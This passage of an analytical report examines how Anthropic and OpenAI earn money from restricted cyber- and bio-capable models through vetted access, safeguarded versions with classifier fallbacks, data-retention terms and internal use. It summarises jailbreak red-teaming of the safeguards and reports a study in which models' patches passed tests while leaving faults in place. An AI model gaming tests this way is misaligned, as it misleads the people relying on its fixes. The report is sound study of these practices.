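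These rules block one of the main ways API revenue grows. Normally, a start-up can build a product on Claude without asking permission, and Anthropic earns more as that product gains users. Under vetted access, Anthropic must approve each business first, and some of the most flexible products cannot be sold at all.

OpenAI bars customers from using Daybreak in services for outsiders and refers them to a separate partner programme. It warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. Its guide to Daybreak explains who can use GPT-6 Cyber but gives no price.

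OpenAI opened its restricted models to a wider group from the start. In April 2026 it announced that users who passed its highest level of verification would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the about 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview at the time. Google, a launch partner in Glasswing, both used Mythos Preview and offered it to other participants through its cloud service.

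### Access for life scientists

Anthropic also restricts Mythos because its abilities in biology could help someone develop a weapon. The generally available Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company worked with the US government to set up a separate scheme for researchers who need those abilities. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that the scheme was still invitation-only in September. Life scientists can now apply, and they pay the same listed price for Mythos 5.2 as security teams.

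OpenAI has a comparable programme for research organisations. Applicants must show who they are, that they have authority to apply, and that the research fits the institution's mission. Under the terms set out in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's losses if someone sues over use that broke the rules. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology, requires a separate application.

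For a university or small biotechnology company, such obligations can add considerable expense on top of the price of the tokens. The institution needs staff to monitor access and takes on legal risks that an ordinary subscriber does not face. This probably reduces demand even among researchers who would pass the checks.

### Why applicants miss out

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the formal programme opened, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Those that gained access include the bank JPMorganChase and the US government. Utilities joined in June, but Anthropic chose not to name them, which makes it hard to compare the organisations that got in with those that did not.

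In an earlier version of its rules, from October, Anthropic said that when it vets applicants, it considers whether it can confirm the organisation's identity and whether the organisation's main business is defensive. It also considers the country's laws, including the risk that someone could force the customer to hand over its access. It is more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Some of those companies presumably have large security budgets, so Anthropic's caution costs it revenue.

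Approval for one level does not guarantee approval for the next. A company that runs a power grid can apply for Defense Access, but running the grid does not by itself qualify it for Specialized Access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and keep using the generally available models in the meantime. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

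### How much 200 customers would have to spend

Suppose Anthropic wanted the 200 or so organisations in Glasswing to supply a tenth of its revenue, which ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The average organisation would have to spend:

(10% × $68 billion) ÷ 200 = $34 million a year

The $34 million per organisation is 68 times the $500,000 that each would have received from an equal division of the April credits. At the current price of Mythos 5.2, and with four input tokens per output token, each organisation would have to use about 2.4 trillion tokens in a year to spend that much. That is slightly more than the whole $100 million fund could buy in April.

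The limits on users make the figure look even less realistic. If each organisation had 25 people with Specialized Access and they did all the work, each person would have to use about $1.4 million of tokens a year. The afternoon-long, 300-call agent session described earlier would cost $72 at the price of Mythos 5.2, so each person would need to run about 50 such sessions every day of the year. Few security teams could deal with so much output. The cap on users does not strictly cap spending, though, because automated scans could do some of the work overnight and an organisation can give more of its staff Defense Access.

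A few customers might spend $34 million a year on security scans. Anthropic's two largest customers each spent about $550 million in 2025, though that money paid for all kinds of work. A big cloud company could perhaps afford the scans, but a water utility almost certainly could not.

Not all of the revenue would be new. A bank that moves its code reviews from Opus to Mythos will spend less on Opus, so Anthropic gains only the amount by which the bank's Mythos spending exceeds the Opus spending it replaces.

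The sums become more plausible with more customers. For 2,000 organisations, the average falls to $3.4 million a year, and for 200,000 it falls to $34,000. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If it approved that many, vetted access could become a large business, but it would be much closer to general sale with an identity check. The two-day target for Defense Access suggests Anthropic is moving in this direction.

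Vetted sales to a few hundred organisations therefore cannot replace general sales for a company of Anthropic's size, but they can add perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For example, 200 customers that spent $2 million each would bring in $400 million, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. For a small developer with revenue of $1 billion, the same $400 million would be 40% of the total.

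### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Partners had verified 129,000 findings by October, according to Anthropic's announcement, cited in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026). The claudenews article cautions that a verified flaw has not necessarily been fixed.

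VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has published the most critical count, based on Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by November 2 and marked only 217 as fixed. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes, while duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity had warned that duplicates would increase, because other people are more likely to find a flaw first if the report waits for months.

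Garrity also counted 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two of them. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because flaws that are fixed before attackers learn of them also never get exploited, and the programme aimed to prevent attacks.

The figure of 217 fixes is correct but somewhat misleading. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed, and the people who maintain the software cannot fix a flaw before they hear about it. Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of the process:

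| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sets of figures and found that VulnCheck had used the number marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of fixes, but it is still low after seven months. Anthropic notes that patches take a long time to create.

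Anthropic also reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. That rate covers only about a sixth of all candidate findings and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) and VulnCheck both reported that, of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This is only one project, and its code may be unusually well tested, but the case shows how much work a weak report can create for a volunteer.

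These counts show little about what paying customers received. The ledger covers open-source software, whose maintainers mostly paid nothing. As KIberblick points out, the ledger omits the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those companies employ engineers to fix their software, so they may well have fixed a larger share of the flaws they found, but the main evidence for their results is their own figures and Anthropic's.

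Slow repair also limits revenue. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found more flaws than people can check, and that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by early October. A customer with a similar backlog gains little by paying for another scan before its engineers have dealt with the findings from the last one.

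Models that could write reliable patches would ease this problem and give customers a reason to buy more tokens. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 with the relaxed filters that vetted customers receive. They asked the models to repair six serious and complex flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The test was small and did not include Mythos, so newer models may do considerably better. Still, the results suggest that customers will need skilled engineers to check patches as well as findings.

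### Customer relations and reputation

Glasswing may be better judged as marketing to the world's largest software buyers than by its direct revenue. It gave Anthropic's staff months of close work with companies such as Apple and JPMorganChase, which might then choose Claude for many other tasks. Nolan wrote in April that Anthropic had found a way to build closer partnerships with some of the biggest companies in enterprise technology.

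The figures support this argument. If Glasswing raised Anthropic's sales of all its models by just 1% in the third quarter, it brought in $170 million, well over the face value of the April credits. The benefit could also last, because a company that has passed Anthropic's checks, set up separate workspaces and trained its security team would have to repeat much of that work to move to OpenAI.

It is harder to show that this happened. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast before April, and several launch partners, such as Amazon and Google, already had strong ties to the company and would probably have bought more from it anyway. The months of lobbying for access are better evidence of a commercial benefit, because they show that organisations outside the programme wanted to deal with Anthropic, though some may have wanted only Mythos.

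A reputation for protecting important software also depends on results. Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Disputes with maintainers like Stenberg could also lose it some goodwill among programmers, who are among its most important customers.

Even if the programme won Anthropic new business, most of that business would be sales of generally available models. A bank that comes to trust the company through Glasswing can buy Claude for its programmers, analysts and call centres. A developer that withheld all its strong models would have far less to sell to that bank.

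## Selling a safeguarded version to everyone

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began selling one model in two versions. Any customer could buy Claude Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous use. Members of Project Glasswing could replace Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters.

A safeguarded version lets a developer sell to customers who don't qualify for vetted access. A shop or an accounting firm, for example, can buy it through the API or a cloud marketplace without approval. The income depends on how often the filters interfere with harmless work and how many customers reject the conditions of sale.

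Anthropic later wrote that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It also rationed Fable 5. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day, but subscribers could use the model at no extra cost only until June 22. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them for usage until it had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. This fits Thompson's argument that subscribers take up scarce chips without paying more. US export controls soon interrupted sales of both models. By November, subscribers to all the paid plans could use the latest Fable model.

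### How Fable 5 handles a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why a shop's payment page keeps crashing. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse, check the request for signs of attempted distillation or dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Ordinary debugging shouldn't trigger them, so Fable 5 answers.

The programmer then asks for a program that uses the fault to take over the shop's server. The cybersecurity classifier flags the request and blocks Fable 5 from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, responds instead, and the programmer sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic preferred this fallback to a refusal because Opus 4.8 is still useful for many tasks. The switch is automatic in most Claude apps, but API customers have to set it up themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

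The fallback largely removes Fable 5's advantage in hacking. In the model's system card, a technical document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks when the classifiers are on.

The biology filter was much broader at launch. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Researchers need this skill to design gene therapies, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

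The distillation filter also protects Anthropic's business. Once a model is on general sale, a competitor can open thousands of accounts to distil it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one known method of distillation. New API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, based on early data. If those sessions were spread evenly, someone who ran 20 a week would trigger a filter about once a week at most. But they are probably concentrated among users such as security engineers, who may see a fallback every day, while an accountant may never see one. A single fallback can also weaken the results of a long job in which an agent makes hundreds of calls.

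Even programmers can notice the difference. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the safeguarded Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, about 8% lower than Mythos 5.1's 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic said the filters probably lowered Fable's scores, because Opus models completed the tasks they flagged.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also had invisible limits on requests about building frontier language models, such as designing a training system for a competing model or a specialised AI chip. As the blogger drkpxl recounts in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic made the model's own answers less useful by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, without notifying the user. The company had disclosed the practice in its 319-page system card.

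Researchers objected at once. By June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with a classifier like those for the other restricted subjects, according to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* in the AI newsletter Interconnects. Users would now see when Opus 4.8 took over. VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* reports that Anthropic said it had made the wrong tradeoff. Interconnects praised the quick change but argued that it did not fully repair trust.

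Customers who pay by the token cannot judge what a model is worth if its developer may quietly weaken some of the answers. A research team could have spent weeks following poor advice without realising that it should try another model. The hidden limits also applied to the work of Anthropic's competitors. A filter on AI chip design may also protect Anthropic's lead, so customers had more reason to doubt the motive for it than for a filter on virus design, which has an obvious public benefit.

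### Easier terms in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic relaxed several conditions when it released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, and it lowered its prices again in November. Prices in the table are per million tokens. Cached text is text the model has already processed and reads again.

| Term | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (August) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input/output price | $10/$50 | $10/$50 | $8/$40 |
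| Cached text | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests | Fable may look for software flaws; Opus 4.8 handles work such as writing attacks | Opus 4.8 still handles work such as writing attacks |
| Biology | Opus 4.8 answers most requests | Fable answers more basic and medical questions; Opus models handle research | Opus 5 answers flagged requests |
| Business customers' data | Anthropic keeps it for at least 30 days | The same by default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers | The same as for Fable 5.1 |

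Anthropic estimated that cutting the price of cached text by 75% would reduce the total bill by about 25% for typical work and by up to about 45% for highly agentic work. Those savings imply that cached text had made up about a third of a typical bill and up to about 60% of a highly agentic one. Anthropic then cut all three prices by a fifth with Fable 5.2. A typical workload that cost $100 in June therefore cost about $75 in September and $60 in November, assuming it used the same number of tokens. For highly agentic work, the cost could fall to about $55 and then $44.

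These cuts made Fable cheaper than its main competitor. When Fable 5.2 appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached tokens, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). The article also cites a report by The Information that Codex, OpenAI's programming product, had been gaining ground on Claude Code because it cost less.

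### The economics of versioning

Economists call it versioning when a seller offers one product at several levels of quality to buyers who value it differently. Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen set out the classic theory in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). Their seller has no competitors and knows that some buyers value quality more than others, but cannot tell which, so it offers everyone the same price list. If a cheaper version is too good, buyers who would have paid a high price for the best version will choose the cheaper one instead. Mussa and Rosen showed that the seller does best by making the cheaper versions worse than it would if it could tell buyers apart, while keeping the best version at full quality.

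In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee studied companies that spend money to make a finished product worse. IBM sold a cheaper version of a laser printer with added instructions that made it pause, so it printed five pages a minute instead of ten. Intel sold a cheaper version of its 486 processor after disabling the part that did fast arithmetic. Deneckere and McAfee found that this practice can benefit the seller and leave every buyer at least as well off as before. Fable 5 is a damaged good in their sense, because Anthropic starts with the full model and pays for classifiers that take some of its abilities away.

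A small example shows what a developer can gain. Suppose 1,000 ordinary buyers would each pay up to $100 for the full model and $97 for the safeguarded one, because they rarely need the abilities it lacks. Another 10 buyers, all specialists, would each pay up to $1,000 for the full model but only $300 for the safeguarded one. Each buyer wants only one version, and running the models costs nothing.

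If the developer sells only the full model to vetted specialists, it earns 10 × $1,000 = $10,000. If it sells both versions, and vetting fixes which one each buyer gets, it earns:

1,000 × $97 + 10 × $1,000 = $107,000

If buyers can choose freely, specialists will not pay $1,000. They could buy the safeguarded version for $97 and get something worth $300 to them, a gain of $203. The full model has to offer them at least the same gain, so the highest price the developer can charge for it is:

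$1,000 − ($300 − $97) = $797

It then earns 1,000 × $97 + 10 × $797 = $104,970. The table adds two further cases for comparison.

| What the developer sells | Safeguarded price | Full price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model to specialists only | Not on sale | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Both versions, with each buyer assigned to one | $97 | $1,000 | $107,000 |
| Both versions, with a free choice | $97 | $797 | $104,970 |
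| Both versions at one price | $97 | $97 | $97,970 |
| Full model to everyone | Not on sale | $100 | $101,000 |

Adding a safeguarded version raises revenue about tenfold in this example, and nearly all of the increase comes from ordinary buyers. The specialists also benefit if they can choose freely, because they pay $203 less than under restricted sale. The size of the general market matters much more to the developer than the exact price of the full model.

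Anthropic's vetting only partly matches the $107,000 case. It stops ordinary buyers from buying Mythos, but a bank's security team can still buy Fable if Mythos costs too much. Therefore, the $104,970 case is a more realistic upper limit.

Sceptics could also use the example to argue that a company might remove abilities from one version to increase its earnings and present the decision as caution. Even if the full model posed no danger, the developer would earn $3,970 more from selling two versions than from selling the full model to everyone at $100.

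### One price for both versions

Anthropic's prices are good evidence against that suspicion. Fable and Mythos cost the same at launch and still did in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer that added filters only to increase its revenue would charge more for the version without them. In the example, a single price of $97 brings in $7,000 less than charging the specialists $797, and $3,030 less than selling the full model to everyone.

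Anthropic sells versions at different prices based on capability and speed, but it does not charge extra for removing safeguards. Fable 5 cost more than Opus 4.8, and faster replies cost extra.

Billing by the token may recover much of the money that a single price seems to give up. Suppose that each specialist uses ten times as many tokens as an ordinary buyer and pays $970 for them. The developer earns $97,000 from ordinary buyers and $9,700 from specialists, or $106,700 in all, while charging everyone the same price per token. Extra tokens require extra compute, so profit would rise by less than revenue. Still, a security team that scans millions of lines of code will probably pay far more than an office worker who asks for help with a few documents.

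Competition also limits how closely Anthropic can follow the theory. Mussa and Rosen assume that the seller is a monopolist, but a specialist who finds Mythos too expensive can apply for OpenAI's security models instead.

### Harmless work that the filters block

In the example, the safeguarded version was worth $97 to ordinary buyers because the filters seldom affected them. A broader filter would make it worth less. If it were worth only $90, the developer would lose $7,000 from ordinary buyers, as much as it gave up by charging the specialists the same price as everyone else.

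Anthropic accepted some of this loss to release Fable 5 sooner. Within 48 hours, security researchers were complaining that Fable blocked legitimate defensive work, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in TokenKarma's *Anthropic's Fable Guardrails Are Restricting Security Research*. When Anthropic restored the model after its suspension, it added a classifier and acknowledged that this flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those errors affected ordinary programmers, a much larger group of customers than security researchers.

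Anthropic estimated that with Fable 5.1, Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let everyone use Fable to look for software flaws, so the figure does not mean that the classifiers had become 60% more accurate. If Anthropic measured the change against the stricter classifier it had added after the suspension, some of the reduction also only reversed an earlier increase in interruptions.

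The biology filters flagged 85% fewer harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This helps students and patients but does little for a drug company, which still has to apply for verification to get Mythos-level help with its research. Until it is approved, the company has little reason to choose Fable over Opus for laboratory research, though it may still want Fable for writing software or analysing contracts.

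### Customers who reject data retention

Some businesses objected more to the conditions of sale than to the filters. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept Fable customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, including when customers buy through cloud marketplaces. It requires the same retention for Mythos customers. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data or use it for any purpose other than safety.

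The company wanted the data because attackers can divide a job into many small requests. A classifier that examines each request separately may find nothing suspicious, even if together they amount to an attack. Storing the requests lets Anthropic look for patterns across sessions and accounts. It can also help reveal when someone has stolen a customer's login details, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains.

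Individual subscribers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. According to Anthropic, the new rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want such terms to protect confidential information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that firms in these industries had been unable to adopt the models, whereas Anthropic wrote that many customers had found this difficult.

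Microsoft was among the first to limit its employees' use of Fable 5. Reuters reported the day after the release that the limits applied while the company's lawyers examined the data retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The block applied to internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Free Press Journal reported that employees could still use other Claude models there. Anthropic therefore lost sales of its most expensive public model but did not necessarily lose Microsoft as a customer. If its chips were busy with other work anyway, the immediate loss may have been small.

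A longer refusal would have been more serious because competitors were working on the same problem. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for that storage.

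Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this temporary exemption, according to its *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still check every request.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described these concessions on data and price as a bigger gain for customers than the improvements to the model. The data concession weakens safety, however. Anthropic had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data, yet for some months it let selected customers use Fable with no data stored. It may have judged that a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone, but a thief can steal a bank's login details, and Anthropic had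 cited the risk of stolen logins as one reason for storing data.

The effect on revenue is hard to estimate because Anthropic has not published how much business it lost. Mowshowitz listed the retention terms among several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, and the rule applied without the exemption for most of that quarter. Anthropic changed the rule within three months, which suggests that the customers who objected were important to it.

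### If the safeguards fail

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of dangerous request. If someone published one for Fable, anyone with a subscription could use abilities that Anthropic sells only to vetted customers.

Anthropic invited outsiders to look for such a method before the release. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Another tester sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. These tests used single requests, which are easier to block than a long conversation. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough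 that it could detect and stop an attacker before the method spread.

The results are encouraging but limited. Twenty-five people working full time would complete 1,000 hours of testing in a week, and criminals who expect to profit from an attack can try for much longer. By the end of August, after nearly three months, including the suspension, Anthropic had still found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in its cybersecurity safeguards.

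A serious failure would also be expensive for Anthropic. In the example with free choice, a developer that had to take the safeguarded version off sale would lose $97,000 of its $104,970 revenue (92%). It could raise the specialists' price again, but this would bring in only about $2,000. A real developer would still have its older models to sell. It might also tighten the filters instead of withdrawing the model, though this would block more harmless work.

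### How OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale

OpenAI also moved from caution to general sale in the summer of 2026, but it delayed its model before any customer had bought it. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unfinished model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the top risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets the precautions a model requires. The company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

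Further tests confirmed the concern, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model a Critical rating, the company's first. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to release the model and had made its testing environments more isolated.

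Sales began two days later, on September 3, when organisations in Daybreak received GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that API customers and subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would follow within days. WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported that the model was reaching ChatGPT users by September 8. The most powerful cybersecurity abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

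OpenAI's terms resembled Anthropic's. Ordinary customers paid for a restricted version, while vetted organisations could apply for more access. Astra's basic price of $10/$50 matched Fable 5.1's, but OpenAI charged four times as much for cached text.

By the public record, OpenAI lost less time than Anthropic had in the spring. The first customers received Astra 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for 63 days before it released Fable 5. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had not announced a release date before August and its engineers kept working on Astra during the delay, so part of the 27 days would have passed before the release anyway.

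The Critical rating delayed general sales by weeks at most, because OpenAI's policy allows it to sell a model with that rating once the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI itself judges whether they are, and each week of delay gives it a financial reason to approve them.

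## Using the model in-house and selling what it produces

A developer can use a model internally while customers wait for it. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work by AI agents, while only certain customers had access.

A developer can still earn money from a model it withholds by using it to build a better model for later sale, selling the finished work it produces, or taking a share of the income from a product invented with its help. A security scan can bring in money within days, while a new drug may take a decade.

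### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and wrote in its risk report that it had no current plans to release it externally. Staff were using both models heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic found Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been over Opus 4.6.

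Model 2 seems to be strongest at research. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 on this test, so small differences in the scores probably mean little. On AECI, a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted the model for internal work.

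Anthropic may not have withheld Model 2 in the sense that it withheld Mythos Preview. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. If so, Anthropic never had a finished product to keep from customers. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that the model was too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic worried its release would speed up other developers.

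### AI research as a business plan

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the steps towards what the company calls "closing the loop", the point at which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. Until 2023, Anthropic's employees wrote code much as people did at other technology companies. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and later used agents that could edit whole files. Agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for closing the loop.

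Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 makes this progression important to investors. Mowshowitz, summarizing the filing in his own words, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, so that AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also lists this process, known as recursive self-improvement, as a risk. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, counts it among six risk factors that concern AI itself, out of nine about safety.

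OpenAI has a similar aim. Peterson notes that it has named an automated AI researcher as a business goal.

### METR's estimate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

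METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounted for 0.8 of that increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on them may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic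 in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That explanation is some evidence that Anthropic considers its research methods commercially valuable. But the company had also been cautious in public about the speed-up from AI, describing it in its August risk report as significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two overall, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models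 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Counts of code are a poor substitute for such an assessment. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considered what Anthropic's rising code output implies about its researchers' productivity. If a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results, an AI that wrote all her code instantly would let her finish at most twice as many projects, because each would still need the same amount of thought. If her code output rose eightfold, either much of the extra code would be of little value or it would be replacing some of the other work. A commenter on Kwa's post described a similar pattern in product development, where AI let people test more ideas but they found good ones about as often as before.

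### From faster research to revenue

Model 2 earns money in this way only if it makes research faster or cheaper, the research produces a model that is better or costs less to run, and customers pay for the result. METR estimated how fast models are improving, but not how much of the improvement came from Model 2 or how much customers will pay for it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's next model will add $500 million a month to its sales and would normally take six months to build. If research goes twice as fast, the model arrives three months early and brings in an extra $1.5 billion. But if the researchers take an additional tenth of the chips that would otherwise serve customers, a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives up about $1.7 billion over those three months. It ends up about $200 million worse off, unless the research also brings lasting savings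 or a longer lead.

Faster research is worth most to a developer whose rivals have not sped up as much. If a competitor is six months behind and both companies start working twice as fast, the competitor reaches the leader's present level in three months. The leader then has half as long to charge a high price for each model, although it also produces new models more often.

Anthropic's accounts do not separate out the gains from using its models in-house. Huxiu reports that the company's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to over $6.6 million a year later, and that its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. AI-assisted research may have contributed to both changes, but sales growth this fast would have produced much the same changes without it.

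Even if internal research with the withheld model succeeds, most of the income will come from selling access to a later model. The research therefore affects the timing of sales and the quality of the product, but the developer still needs customers who pay by the token or the month.

### Selling the results of security scans

Selling finished work brings in revenue sooner. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, comes closest to doing this with a restricted model, because customers get a list of flaws without direct access to Mythos 5.

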